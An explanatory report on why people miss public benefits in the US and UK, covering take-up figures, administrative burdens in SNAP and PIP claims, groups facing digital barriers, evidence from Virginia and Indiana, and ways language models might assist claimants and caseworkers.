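# Language models and the digital divide in access to public services

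## What makes online public services hard to use, and how can a language model help?

Public benefits are payments and services that governments provide to people who meet set conditions, such as having a low income, having a disability or being old. In the United States and the United Kingdom, people increasingly claim them through websites. The digital divide is the gap between people who can use these sites easily and people who cannot, because they lack a device, a connection, skills or confidence, or because the site's design shuts them out. The gap matters especially for benefits because the poverty and illness that qualify people for help also make forms harder to complete. Language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, interpret and produce text. They might help people claim benefits, since claiming consists largely of reading and writing.

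### How much goes unclaimed

Take-up is the share of people entitled to a benefit who receive it. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) measures it in two ways, according to its *Background information and methodology for financial year ending 2024* (2025). Caseload take-up compares the number of recipients with the number there would be if everyone entitled claimed. Expenditure take-up makes the same comparison for the amount of money paid out. DWP links a household survey to administrative records to see who already receives the benefit, then models who else would qualify. It estimated that up to 910,000 families entitled to Pension Credit, which tops up the income of poorer pensioners, did not receive it in the year to March 2024, leaving up to £2.5 billion unclaimed, according to IFA Magazine's *Call for stronger pension awareness as almost a million retirees miss out*.

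Those official statistics cover only pensioners. In October 2025 DWP was still developing a measure for Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, so any national total must come from outside government. In *Missing Out 2025*, Ghelani, Godoy and Hession (2025) put the total value of unclaimed support at £24.1 billion for Great Britain in 2025/26. They estimated the number and value of missed claims for each benefit and added up the values. Their employer, Policy in Practice, supplies benefit calculators to councils and companies, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The total also includes "social tariffs", meaning cheaper broadband and water for poorer households, which many people would not consider benefits.

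*A Safety Net with 100 Percent Participation* (2023), from the Urban Institute, a Washington think tank, compares what US families receive from seven programmes with what they are eligible to receive, and finds a difference of $266 billion. Route Fifty's *What if we had fully funded safety net programs?* (2023) reports this figure but cautions that it ignores the way one benefit can reduce another. People could not have received all of this money just by applying, because some programmes have fixed budgets and eligible families go without when the money runs out.

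Estimates for a single programme can differ widely too, as they do for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US food benefit formerly called food stamps. The news service The Center Square, citing the Urban Institute's *State of the Safety Net* (2026), reported that 69.1 million people were eligible in 2023 and 57% of them received SNAP, which left 29.4 million without it. *The Benefits Enrollment Field Guide*, from the nonprofit Code for America, put the number missing out at nearly 7 million, which would imply take-up of around 85%. The agencies know fairly well how many people they pay, so most of the disagreement must be over who is eligible. SNAP admits some households through income and asset tests and others because they already take part in certain other programmes, so an estimate that models only the tests will find fewer eligible people. Participation has since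 fallen by more than 4.5 million, according to *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank, as states respond to a federal law that cuts SNAP and moves some of its cost onto them.

### The three costs of claiming

The standard account of why people go without benefits they are entitled to comes from *Administrative Burden: Policymaking by Other Means* (2018), by the public policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan. It divides the burdens of dealing with the state into three kinds of cost. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a programme exists, whether it applies to you and how its procedures work. Compliance costs are the time and money spent meeting its requirements, such as filling in forms, collecting papers and travelling to an office. Psychological costs are the stress,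 loss of autonomy and stigma. Herd and Moynihan argue that governments can restrict a benefit through its procedures without changing who is entitled to it.

These burdens make one another worse. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (Jo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which lighter compliance requirements also reduced stress. It also cites a finding that 27% of people who probably qualified for SNAP but did not take part named stigma as a barrier. Using a different approach, Ghelani and colleagues attribute missed claims in Britain to a similar set of causes: lack of awareness, complexity and stigma.

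### One SNAP application, step by step

SNAP helped more than 41 million people in an average month of 2024, according to CBPP's *The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)*. States run it under federal rules, so the details below vary by state. Many states use one online application for both SNAP and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Code for America's figures, mostly from 2024, cover applications for SNAP, Medicaid and three other programmes together.

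1. Finding the programme. The applicant has to know that SNAP exists and judge whether it covers them. Under the income and asset tests, a household's gross monthly income must be no more than 130% of the federal poverty level, its income after deductions no more than 100%, and its assets within $3,000 for fiscal year 2027, with easier terms for households that include an elderly or disabled person, according to Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)*. This is a learning cost with a psychological one mixed in: Linda Giannarelli of the Urban Institute told The Center Square that people may assume the help is for those much worse off. They fail by never applying.

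2. Creating an account. Nearly 70% of the online applications require one. The applicant must confirm an email address, invent a complicated password, set security questions and solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out. All of this is compliance cost, and someone who cannot get into an old email account may give up before seeing a single question about food or income.

3. Proving identity. In 28 states at least one application requires or nudges people to answer multiple-choice questions about their credit history and personal data. The cost is again one of compliance, but effort does not always overcome it. A person who has never borrowed may have too thin a credit file to pass. The federal agency in charge of SNAP has told states that people must be able to file online without verifying their identity, though a badly placed identity check can still stop them.

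4. Answering household and income questions. Learning and compliance costs meet here. The applicant must decide who belongs to the household (a partner who stays half the week, a cousin on the sofa) and turn irregular wages into the figures the agency wants. Code for America found applications with no guidance on whom to include and with hard-to-see buttons for adding another person or job. Many people do all this on a phone, though only 53% of programmes had a website that adapts to a small screen. A wrong answer can delay the claim or sink it.

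5. Uploading documents. The state wants proof, such as pay stubs and a lease. Some states accept a photograph from a phone; elsewhere the applicant has to fax, post or hand-deliver the papers. This is a compliance cost, and a cleaner who takes cash and rents a room on a handshake may have nothing to send.

6. The interview. A government official then questions the applicant. Keeping the appointment is a compliance cost, and the conversation can be a psychological one. Applicants told Jo and colleagues that hostile or suspicious officials made them feel like criminals, while supportive ones encouraged them to be open. People fail by missing the appointment, or by holding back facts that would have helped them.

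7. The decision. It arrives in bureaucratic language, with calculations. Understanding it is a learning cost, and someone who cannot tell whether they earned too much or left out a payslip does not know what to put right.

8. The renewal. Recipients must periodically prove their eligibility again, and must report changes such as a pay rise or a new member of the household. The compliance cost therefore never quite ends. A recipient who misses a renewal can lose the benefit while still qualifying for it, and failing to report a change can lead to fraud charges.

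Oregon's experience suggests that much of this burden comes from the design of applications rather than the rules. Code for America estimated that a resident in 2019 needed 80 minutes to apply for Medicaid and, separately, for SNAP and cash assistance. After the state merged and streamlined the applications, applying for all three took as little as 15 minutes.

A procedural denial is the refusal or loss of a benefit because of a missed step or document rather than ineligibility. CBPP's *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* reports that one in three SNAP applicants receives one. Some of these applicants would presumably have failed the income test, so the figure is not a count of eligible people turned away. It also leaves out people who gave up at the account page and never applied. CBPP's *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect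 Food Assistance* notes that SNAP's official error rate excludes wrongful procedural denials. A state can therefore lower its measured error rate while refusing more people who qualify.

### PIP, a claim that turns on written answers

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) is a UK benefit that helps with the extra living costs of a long-term illness or disability. About 3.5 million people in England and Wales were entitled to it in July 2024. Eligibility depends on how a condition affects everyday tasks, not on income or employment. Claimants have to explain these effects in writing, on a long form called the PIP2, before an assessment.

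Missing documents can cause a SNAP application to fail, but a PIP claimant can have every relevant document and still fail to convey what daily life is like. DWP's *Applicants’ Journeys to Claiming PIP* (2025) draws on interviews with 50 applicants and 31 advisers, and on focus groups with people who had a long-term condition but did not claim. Many wrongly believed that having a job ruled them out. People who had lived with a condition for years had often learned to cope and did not think of themselves as disabled, which probably makes their difficulties harder to describe in writing. The form was harder still for people whose conditions come and go. Applicants with low literacy generally struggled to finish it without practical help, and one adviser at a community service said that more than half of its clients could not read or write.

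### Four ways for a language model to enter the process

The simplest way a language model can help is by explaining the rules. A chatbot is a language model that people use through conversation; it answers questions but does not act on websites. It could tell someone that having a job does not rule out PIP, explain whom SNAP counts as part of a household, or put a refusal letter into plain English. This help could lower learning costs. A chatbot may also lower psychological costs, because people can ask it questions without admitting ignorance to an official. Jo and colleagues gave ten SNAP applicants a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and a state policy manual, and had them ask about a simulated rejection letter or their own experience. Participants expected to speak more freely with it than with a person.

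The researchers concluded that such tools also create burdens, many of which involve deciding how far to trust the answers. Their sample was unusual. All ten interviewees had been refused SNAP at least once, but nine had a bachelor's or professional degree, and on average they rated their digital skills at four out of five. The interviews could not show how a chatbot would serve someone who finds a password reset difficult.

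Drafting is the use of language models that best suits claims for Personal Independence Payment (PIP). A claimant can type or dictate rough notes and get back an orderly account to check and send. She can do the same for an appeal or a complaint. This reduces the work of writing, and perhaps some of the dread. But the model can work only from what the claimant tells it. If she leaves out her bad days, the draft will too, unless the model asks about them or, worse, makes some up. Someone who cannot read the draft cannot easily check it. A well-written account also does not replace medical evidence such as a doctor's letter.

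An AI agent can go further and fill in the form itself. Nava, a company that builds software for government services, is testing one in its *Form-Filling Assistant*. The agent completes applications on benefit websites, then a caseworker (someone, usually at a charity, who helps clients claim benefits) reviews them, fills any gaps and submits them. This reduces the compliance burden, mainly the work of typing the same facts into one website after another. Agents may not do this accurately, and even a flawless one would run into CAPTCHAs, which are designed to block automated programs, and identity questions that only the applicant can answer. It also could not supply a lease the applicant does not have or attend the interview.

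All three uses assume that the claimant, or someone nearby, has a device and a connection. A model can instead support a human helper, so that the client needs no phone, password or skill at questioning a chatbot. The helper can also notice shame or confusion and respond to it. Nava has also built a chatbot for caseworkers that finds passages in programme rules and explains them in plain language while the caseworker deals with the client. Code for America and the AI company Anthropic are developing a similar tool, the SNAP Policy Navigator, for the government staff who handle claims. The model reduces the helper's learning cost and, if it also fills in forms, some of the compliance cost. The client still has to find a helper who has time and bring the payslips.

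## Who struggles most with online government forms?

### How many people need help

Nearly one in five people in the UK say they cannot use online government services without support, according to the Digital Poverty Alliance's *DPA report reveals barriers to digital government services*. The charity surveyed a nationally representative sample of more than 2,000 people about services including Universal Credit, Pension Credit, driving licences and school admissions. It also surveyed families from one of its own programmes and held focus groups in Sunderland and Medway with people in digital poverty. Cognizant, an IT company with a public-sector business, paid for the research.

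About a quarter of respondents (26%) said they often ran into problems. Sources disagree about what another widely reported figure, 58%, measures. The charity's summary gives it as the share of people who have had trouble logging in, but Digital Poverty Alliance's *DPA webinar to discuss improving access to digital government services* (2026) gives it as the share who have problems of any kind at least occasionally. Under either definition, someone who forgot a password once might be counted. Press accounts also disagree about how many people would be stuck without help from friends, family or charities. Consultancy.uk's *Digitisation risks shutting citizens out of essential government services* (2026) puts the share at nearly a fifth, while Computer Weekly's *Digital government services increase accessibility gap* puts it at almost a quarter.

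Surprisingly, people aged 18 to 24 reported some of the greatest barriers, including lower confidence, less reliable internet and less access to a suitable device. Computer Weekly reports that 40% of younger adults have difficulty and suggests that relying on phones is the likely cause. Many of them may also be dealing with the state for the first time. But any survey that recruits people online would tend to produce this pattern even if older people struggled more, because it reaches only older people who are comfortable enough to answer an online questionnaire.

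Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, had been collecting about a fifth of one survey's sample online, a practice left over from the pandemic. In 2026 it went back to face-to-face interviews because they give "the best representation of the offline population", according to Ofcom's *Technology Tracker 2026 technical report* (2026).

Even face-to-face surveys miss some people. *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), DWP's collection of evidence on the benefit, draws on several national disability surveys that cover only private households. They leave out people in care homes and prisons, and presumably people sleeping rough, so the published figures probably understate the difficulties of the people who are worst off.

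### Why internet access is a poor measure

About 6% of UK adults had no internet at home in Ofcom's 2026 figures, as the broadband news site ISPreview reported. Far more than that are unable to claim online, because many people who have internet access lack basic digital skills. Good Things Foundation's *What We Know About Digital Inclusion*, a 2024 overview of UK data, put the share of adults who were offline at 3%, or about 1.6 million people. It put the share who lacked the most elementary digital skills at 15%, or about 7.9 million, which means roughly four people were online without those skills for every one who was offline.

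A looser definition gives a much larger number. In October 2026 the same charity published polling in which 62% of UK adults faced at least one challenge with digital technology, and only half felt confident doing most of what they needed to do online. Good Things Foundation's *Three-quarters of adults facing digital barriers are of working age* also reports that almost half of those facing barriers live on less than £30,000 a year. Many people in the 62% could surely finish a benefit claim, perhaps with some frustration.

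The best evidence on what people do online covers older people in England. For *Digital Done Right* (2026), the charity Age UK analysed answers from 2023–24 to the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing, a survey of thousands of older people. It sorted people aged 65 and over into four groups by how, where and how often they used the internet.

| Group in Age UK's analysis | Share of over-65s | Looked up government services online | Used a government service online, such as claiming a benefit |
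|---|---|---|---|
| Digitally included | 15% | 100% | 34% |
| Partially digitally included | 47% | 49% | 14% |
| Partially digitally excluded | 25% | 22% | 7% |
| Digitally excluded | 13% | None | None |

Among over-65s, 87% go online at least sometimes and 61% bank online, but only 14% had used a government service online. Some of the gap reflects how often people need each service, since a person may bank every week and claim a benefit once in ten years. The 14% figure therefore does not measure failure, but it does suggest that few older people get any practice with online government forms, so even someone who is online every day may be a beginner at them.

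### Older people

Older people who are not online cannot even start an online form. About 1.4 million over-65s in England never use the internet. Of these, 49% said their IT skills were not good enough and 30% said they did not trust the internet. Only 11% said it was too expensive, so free broadband would not get most of them online. Across the whole UK, 21% of over-65s have no internet at home, according to Ofcom figures reported by ISPreview in 2025.

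Older people who do go online tend to get stuck on accounts and passwords. Age UK's *Offline and overlooked* reports that 4.7 million older people lack the basic skills needed to use the internet, such as logging on to a device and joining a Wi-Fi network. Passwords are harder to remember as memory fails, and stiff fingers make touchscreens harder to use. The share of people who use government services online falls steadily with age, from 18% of those aged 65 to 74 to 6% of those over 85.

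An offline route helps only if people can find it. One person told Age UK that they rang up for a Blue Badge, the parking permit for disabled people, and were directed to the website. Some councils have responded to such complaints. Age UK (2025) reported that more London boroughs now let residents apply offline for Blue Badges, Housing Benefit and Council Tax reductions, though its local branches still saw significant barriers.

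Age is only a rough guide to who struggles with online forms. Age UK interviewed an 85-year-old engineer who tracks his household spending in Excel. Older people with disabilities, poor health or money trouble are more likely to be in the two excluded groups, and they are also the most likely to need benefits.

### Disabled people

The most detailed recent interviews with disabled claimants are in DWP's *Additional Support Needs in the PIP Claim Journey* (2025). Between February and April 2024, the research company Basis Social interviewed 52 people claiming PIP, and spoke to 17 of them again after their claims had progressed. It also interviewed advisers from eight voluntary organisations. DWP supplied the list of applicants, so the study could not include anyone who gave up before making a claim.

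Only three of the 52 participants had used the online version of the PIP2 form. The rest were talking about the paper form or guessing what a website would be like. The study is therefore weak evidence about the online form, but it helps test the idea that digitisation causes most of the trouble, because many of the problems below arise on paper.

The advisers said the print on the paper form was too small for people with sight loss. A website can enlarge the text, and a screen reader (software that reads a page aloud) can read it to them if the designers have labelled every button and field. A blind applicant can get stuck wherever a label is missing. The American Foundation for the Blind's *Barriers to Digital Inclusion* (2023) describes lost independence and frustration as results of such faults. US law requires federal agencies to make their sites accessible. The Government Accountability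 Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, sent anonymous feedback about real faults to 23 agencies, and 14 fixed them, according to GAO's *Federal Accessibility*. GAO also found that the Department of Agriculture, which oversees SNAP, had an outdated accessibility policy, but states run the SNAP application sites, so this is only indirect evidence about those sites.

People with impaired movement are more likely to get stuck on the long written answers. Thirty-four of the 52 PIP applicants had such a condition. Some found writing physically difficult, and fatigue, often a symptom of their condition, made a long form harder. An online form might be better for them if it accepted dictation and let them save their progress, as some applicants expected.

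Cognitive conditions cause trouble earlier, when applicants try to understand the question. Applicants with dyslexia, ADHD or learning difficulties said the amount of reading was overwhelming. A man who had had a stroke knew what he wanted to say but doubted that he had said it well. One woman was "just so confused" when she read the form alone, and found it easier to answer once her daughter read the questions out. Text-to-speech software could also read the questions out, but it would not help applicants decide what to include, how much detail to give or whether to repeat something from an earlier answer. Many applicants were unsure about all of these.

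For people with mental health conditions, the first obstacle can be the phone call that starts a claim. Applicants dreaded disclosing personal matters to a stranger, and some waited an hour on hold to do it. Many did not know they could ask for a paper form instead. The next step is the PIP2 form. DWP acknowledges that its questions are less relevant to mental health and neurodevelopmental conditions than to physical disabilities, and that describing traumatic experiences can re-traumatise people. The form is also difficult for people whose conditions fluctuate. To score points for a difficulty, a claimant must have it on more than half the days in a year, so someone with good weeks and terrible weeks has to estimate how often it affects them over the whole year.

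One applicant with anxiety and depression received a call from DWP the day before the assessment and said they would not have attended without it. No one else in the study reported such a call. DWP puts a marker on the records of some people with severe mental health conditions, learning difficulties or memory problems to show that they need extra support. Thirty of the 52 applicants had this marker, but DWP's researchers found no difference between their needs and those of the other applicants, and no sign that they had received different help because of it.

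### People who read little, and speakers of other languages

People with low literacy can often explain a disability well aloud. Their claims fail when they have to fill in the written form or, later, read the decision letter. Several applicants for Personal Independence Payment (PIP) found the assessment easier than the written PIP2 form because it was a conversation. Moving a form online does little for this group unless the website can read questions aloud and transcribe spoken answers, and it adds menus, error messages and typing to the difficulties they already have.

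Advisers told DWP's researchers that they often saw a "language and literacy barrier", and that some of the people affected did not have English as a first language. These claimants may fail at the first step, finding out about the benefit. *Invisible Barriers* (2025), by MJ Salas, Yonaira Rivera and Vivek Singh of Rutgers University, examined chatbots on the SNAP websites of all 50 US states and six territories. Eleven sites had one. Only four supported Spanish, the most common language in the United States after English, and the chatbots often misread nuanced questions, especially in Spanish. Only Montana's could screen people for eligibility.

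On seven of the eleven sites in the audit, the chatbot could help only people who could already read the rest of the site in English. This gives some reason to doubt that such tools will help people who struggle with English-only pages. However, the audit covered chatbots rather than application forms, and a site without a chatbot may still have good pages in Spanish.

### People with only a phone, or no connection

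In the UK, 18% of internet users go online only by smartphone, according to Ofcom figures in YouthLink Scotland's *AI is on the rise*. In the United States, about 91% of adults own a smartphone, and Digitunity's *The Smartphone-Only Assumption in Program Design and Policy* (2026) argues that benefit systems treat phones and computers as interchangeable even though they suit different tasks. Digitunity has an interest in this argument because it campaigns for wider computer ownership, but a PIP applicant also said of the PIP2 form that "you couldn't fill it in on a phone, it's too complicated".

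People who have only a phone tend to fail at the long answers, where they must type paragraphs with their thumbs and cannot see the question and answer together. A phone is better for photographing a payslip, if the site accepts photographs. A US claimant may also need to be online after the decision. Digitunity's *32.9 Million People Can’t Access Critical US Government Services* reports that the federal government is phasing out paper cheques, so people need an online bank account to receive and view payments.

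A poor internet connection can cut off an online claim at any point. One in ten respondents to the Digital Poverty Alliance survey lacked reliable internet for government services. *Digitisation risks shutting citizens out of essential government services* reports that participants in the research described running out of mobile data and having poor signal at home. Around a million UK adults depend entirely on Wi-Fi outside the home, according to Good Things Foundation. They can use a café or library, but strangers may be sitting nearby while they enter their bank details or describe how they manage using the toilet.

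### People without documents, and people in crisis

Someone without a passport or driving licence is likely to fail the identity check, even if they read well and have good broadband. The Digital Poverty Alliance lists identity verification, logging in and filling in forms among the points where people have difficulty. Computer Weekly's *Digital ID must not deepen exclusion* describes UK government proposals under which a digital ID stored on a smartphone could become the default proof of identity by 2029. The problem may then grow, because people would need a suitable phone as well as identity documents.

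People are usually in crisis when they make a claim, so those in crisis are hardly a separate group. DWP's researchers found that new PIP claims were typically prompted by a change in someone's finances, more often a loss of income or a rise in living costs than the cost of the condition itself. Applicants therefore started out anxious and short of money. They had four weeks to complete the PIP2 and gather medical evidence, and some of that time had passed before the form arrived in the post. Applicants fail by missing this deadline, as one woman did because the daughter who helps her was busy over Christmas and she "didn't know who else to ask". Applicants can request more time, but advisers said that few know this.

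### How the barriers add up

A claimant has to get through every step, so moderate difficulties at several steps can be as damaging as one severe difficulty. As an illustration, if a claim has eight steps and a person has an independent 90% chance of passing each one, their chance of finishing is about 43%. With a 70% chance at each step, it is about 6%. If a reform removes one step, the first person's chance rises from 43% to 48% and the second person's from 6% to 8%. Fixing one step at a time therefore gives the most help to people who were already fairly likely to finish.

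Real steps are not independent like this. A device that works poorly on the account page will work poorly on the upload page too, and one good helper can get someone through all eight steps. The same people also tend to face several barriers at once. In the Age UK analysis, disability, poor health and money trouble are all associated with being offline. DWP's researchers noticed that applicants who lacked a smartphone or confidence online often lacked friends and family as well, sometimes because their condition made it hard to be around people.

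This clustering also removes the ways around a barrier. A person who cannot use the website can phone, unless anxiety makes that impossible. A relative could phone for them, if they have one. A charity might help, but the claimant has to know that it exists and get an appointment. Each alternative looks adequate to an official who considers it separately.

### Who does the helping now

Most help with online tasks appears to be unpaid. Over 2.2 million UK adults depend on others to go online for them, according to Good Things Foundation. ISPreview reported that, in Ofcom's 2026 figures, 42% of adults without home internet had asked someone to do something online for them; of these, 56% had wanted shopping done and 37% had needed an online health service. Two-thirds of the older people in Age UK's "partially digitally excluded" group have help to go online some or all of the time.

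With a PIP claim, the helper usually acts as a scribe. A daughter or friend reads out each question, writes down the spoken answer, and helps the claimant structure it and decide what to leave out. This takes skill, which helpers have mostly learned from their own claims or those of friends.

Claimants without such a relative can try a government helpline. Six in ten respondents to the Digital Poverty Alliance survey had phoned one, and 61% of those found it helpful, but participants also described long waits and staff who sent them back to the website. Arvind, who is 79 and campaigns with Age UK, remembers getting help at the library a few years ago but says that libraries have since closed. When he tells officials that he has no computer, they ask whether a grandchild or a neighbour could help. He finds the idea of taking his forms to a neighbour absurd.

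Charities provide the most expert help, but advisers told DWP's researchers that demand greatly outstrips supply, and charities often have no funding for this work. Good Things Foundation supports more than 5,000 community organisations and libraries, which helped over 150,000 people in the past year. That is about one for every fifteen people who depend on others to go online, though the two groups will only partly overlap.

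The time needed to help someone varies a good deal. At Starting Point, a community organisation in Stockport, a worker spent two hours with a man who had struggled for a year to get healthcare online. By the end he had the NHS app, a GP and an appointment for the next day. A PIP2 form with medical evidence would probably take longer. If each of the 2.2 million people who depend on others needed one two-hour session a year, their helpers would spend 4.4 million hours, roughly what 2,500 full-time staff work in a year.

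Claimants who get help with the PIP2 form lose some privacy. To complete it honestly, they must describe washing, dressing and their worst days, and the person writing this down may be their son or daughter. One man told the researchers things he would not have said in front of his wife, because he did not want his family to know how bad he felt. Some applicants would have preferred a stranger to write down their answers, but this kind of help is hard to find. Others put off asking until the deadline was close. Holding back can also weaken a claim, because the omitted details might have earned the claimant points.

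People who help with online forms may learn the claimant's passwords and see their bank accounts. Age UK warns that older people sometimes have to depend on someone they barely know, who may not act in their interests. Even when the helper is honest, the claimant usually doesn't learn to use the account and has to ask for help again with the next form. Karen, who is 67 and has never been able to use a computer, told the charity, "I feel I've had choice taken away."

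## Who gained when benefit applications went online?

Enrolment records from before and after a change can show whether people miss out on benefits because a website is difficult to use, while surveys and interviews can show only who finds it difficult. The two most useful studies both cover three US programmes: SNAP, Medicaid and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which pays cash to poor families with children. Virginia added a website and kept its local offices, and enrolment rose slightly, though not detectably among people over 65. Indiana replaced face-to-face help with call centres and a website, and enrolment fell sharply.

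### Virginia adds a website

Before October 2012, Virginians applied for all three programmes on a paper form, which they took or posted to a local office. Each county had roughly one office. The form used technical language, and staff could explain it only during business hours. CommonHelp, the portal that the state launched that month, let people apply and renew online at any hour. It suggested programmes they might qualify for and used questions at the reading level of a 12- or 13-year-old. People could still apply on paper. From January 2015 they could also upload documents, so they no longer had to visit an office.

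In *Who Benefits from Digitizing Public Programs?*, the economists Cholli and Wu (2026) estimated the portal's effect by comparing enrolment in zip codes (postal areas) near and far from the same county office. A simple before-and-after comparison would reveal little about the portal, because enrolment also rises and falls with the economy. A portal that saves a trip helps someone fifteen miles from the office more than someone around the corner, so enrolment should grow faster in distant areas once the portal opens. They used the state's records of every recipient to count the programmes received in each zip code each month from 2010 to 2015. Comparing zip codes served by the same office kept broad differences between town and country out of the result.

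In simplified form, their model is:

expected programmes received = exp(β × distance × after + α × distance + other terms)

"After" is 0 before the launch and 1 from then on. The α term measures the gap between near and far areas that existed all along. The other terms control for differences between counties, statewide monthly changes, each county's own trend, and shifts in population and poverty. β is the change per mile after the launch, which Cholli and Wu report as a percentage per ten miles, exp(10β) − 1. With an effect of 2%, a zip code ten miles from the office with 1,000 enrolments would gain 20 more than if it were next to the office.

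The method works only if near and far areas would have followed the same path without the portal. They followed the same path for almost three years before it launched. The gap opened in the quarter after the launch and widened sharply again when uploads began, and few other causes would fit both dates.

For every ten miles of travel saved, the number of programmes received rose by 1.7% among children, whose parents usually apply on their behalf, and by 2.0% among adults aged 18 to 64. Among people aged 65 and over, it rose by 0.1%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Cholli and Wu estimate that the saved travel raised total enrolment by about 1%, which is small compared with the number of eligible people who are not enrolled.

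The estimate for older people is imprecise. Its standard error is about one percentage point, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −1.8% to 2.0%. The difference between older people and working-age adults is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03), but the difference between older people and children is less certain (p = 0.09).

Older people had room to gain, since fewer than 30% of low-income Virginians over 65 received SNAP, compared with more than half of those aged 25 to 55. Distance also seems to have deterred them. They received 11.2% fewer programmes per head for every ten miles they lived from the office, a larger drop than for children and a slightly smaller one than for working-age adults.

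### How much does internet access explain?

Cholli and Wu think older people failed to respond mainly because they could not get online. The portal was originally designed for desktop computers, and in 2013 only 30% to 50% of Virginians over 65 had high-speed internet, depending on their age. To test this idea, the researchers divided counties by whether at least 20% of households had fast broadband.

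| Change in programmes received, per ten miles | Counties with less broadband | Counties with more broadband |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| Adults aged 18–64 | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| Adults aged 65 and over | −1.3% | 0.5% |

Only the 2.4% and the 2.9% are statistically distinguishable from zero. Cholli and Wu also calculated a "predicted digital access" score for each of the six groups by multiplying the share of low-income people of that age who had internet access by the share of households in those counties with fast broadband. A straight line relating the six effects to the six scores accounted for about 84% of the variation in the effects. This figure describes how well internet access predicts which groups gained, not the share of older people's missing claims that is explained by a lack of internet.

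There are only six data points, and the broadband share is either 10% or 60% because the federal data come in bands. Anything else that is scarcer among older people and in poorly connected counties would show a similar pattern. Confidence with computers is a likely example, and Cholli and Wu point out that problems with sight and cognition become more common with age. Many people in the UK are online but lack basic digital skills, so Cholli and Wu's score probably reflects the ability to use a website as well as having a connection.

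The gap between working-age and older people also appeared within single programmes, so it did not arise only because older people rarely receive TANF. SNAP receipt rose by 2.0% per ten miles among working-age adults and 0.6% among older people, while Medicaid receipt changed by 1.9% and −0.2%. The size of the benefit does not explain the gap either. Older recipients got less from SNAP than working-age adults did ($77 a month per person against $137) but more from Medicaid ($1,075 against $778), and they did not respond to the portal in either programme.

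Households without children gained almost as much from the portal as those with children, and working-age adults without wages, who had no payslips to upload, gained about as much as those whose wages varied a lot. Social Security pensions and Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, did not seem to be replacing the three programmes. Among existing recipients, SNAP and Medicaid receipt did not drop sharply at 62, when people first qualify for Social Security pensions, or at 65, when they first qualify for Medicare.

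The remaining explanation, that older people wanted the benefits less, is hard to reconcile with experiments in which they claimed more once someone offered them personal help. Cholli and Wu also found an effect close to zero among older people who had used the programmes between 2007 and 2011, and so had evidently wanted them. The estimate for older people with no such history was 3.7%. That result is only weakly significant and could easily arise by chance among so many subgroups, but some older newcomers may have used the portal.

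### Indiana removes the local official

Virginia's older residents could carry on as before, but Indiana took away the arrangement people were used to. In December 2006 the state gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to process applications and renewals for the same three programmes, hoping to cut fraud and costs and make claiming more convenient. About 1,500 of the 2,200 staff at the state's welfare agency moved to IBM's call centres. Until then, a local official had guided each family through the process. Under the new system, cases became tasks in a computerised queue, and applicants spoke to a different person every time they rang.

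The call centres could not cope. Staff often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and the notices people received did not identify the mistake. By early 2009 the system had lost nearly 283,000 documents. One woman who missed an interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer lost her benefits even though she rang to explain.

These failures halted the rollout of IBM's system after it had reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties, in three waves between October 2007 and May 2008. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) compares those counties with the ones that kept their local staff, leaving out the two most populous. SNAP enrolment in the two sets of counties had moved in parallel for 18 years. The recession that began during the rollout could have skewed the comparison, but unemployment followed similar paths in both sets.

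One year after the change, enrolment in the automated counties was lower than it would otherwise have been by 24% for TANF, 15% for SNAP and 4% for Medicaid. People must prove their eligibility again every six months for TANF, but typically once a year for Medicaid. Among people who had been receiving all three benefits, the reduction was also largest for TANF and smallest for Medicaid, so the procedures explain most of the difference between programmes, rather than the kind of person on each one. Indiana ended the contract in December 2009 and moved eligibility work back to local offices. Four years later, Medicaid enrolment in the automated counties was still 2% lower.

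Wu and Meyer also linked the benefit records to tax records to see who lost benefits. People who dropped off SNAP in the automated counties were needier than those who dropped off elsewhere. Their earlier incomes were 7.9% lower, disability was 5.1% more common among them, and they had been on the programme 9.3% longer. But successful new applicants in the automated counties were also poorer than those elsewhere, which implies that, among applicants, the hassle had mostly deterred the better-off.

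Wu and Meyer suggest that a burdensome process puts off both the people who need a benefit least and those least able to cope with paperwork. The first group are mainly new applicants, while the second are mostly already on the programme and fail at renewal. People who remained on SNAP in the automated counties were, on average, slightly poorer than before, so an official who looked only at that average might have missed this difference and concluded that the new system was directing help to the right people.

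### Adding a channel and replacing one

IBM's system in Indiana was so badly run that the case can't show whether a website helps people when offices stay open and harms them when offices close. A cleaner test came in March 2020, when the pandemic led the US Social Security Administration to close its offices to nearly all visitors for two years. People could still apply for disability benefits by phone or online. *Effects of Suspending In-Person Services at Social Security Administration Field Offices* (Farid, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) compared counties that had an office with similar counties that did not.

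Farid and colleagues estimated that the suspension cut applications by about 6%. Some 45% of the people who would have applied in person seem to have phoned instead. The researchers found no sign that a significant share went online, so most of the rest apparently did not apply. The true loss may be larger, because people in the comparison counties had also been using offices across the county line. Before the closure, 30% of in-person applicants had not finished high school, compared with 20% of online applicants. Even so, the researchers found no evidence that less educated people, older people or those who did not speak English were affected more than others.

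Studies of permanent office closures also find that fewer people receive benefits afterwards, but they differ on who loses out. The economists Deshpande and Li found that the number of people receiving disability benefits fell by 13% around closed Social Security offices, and fell especially sharply among people with little education and low earnings. *The effects of field office closures on social assistance take-up and targeting* reports an 11.5% drop in local welfare caseloads, spread across most kinds of recipient.

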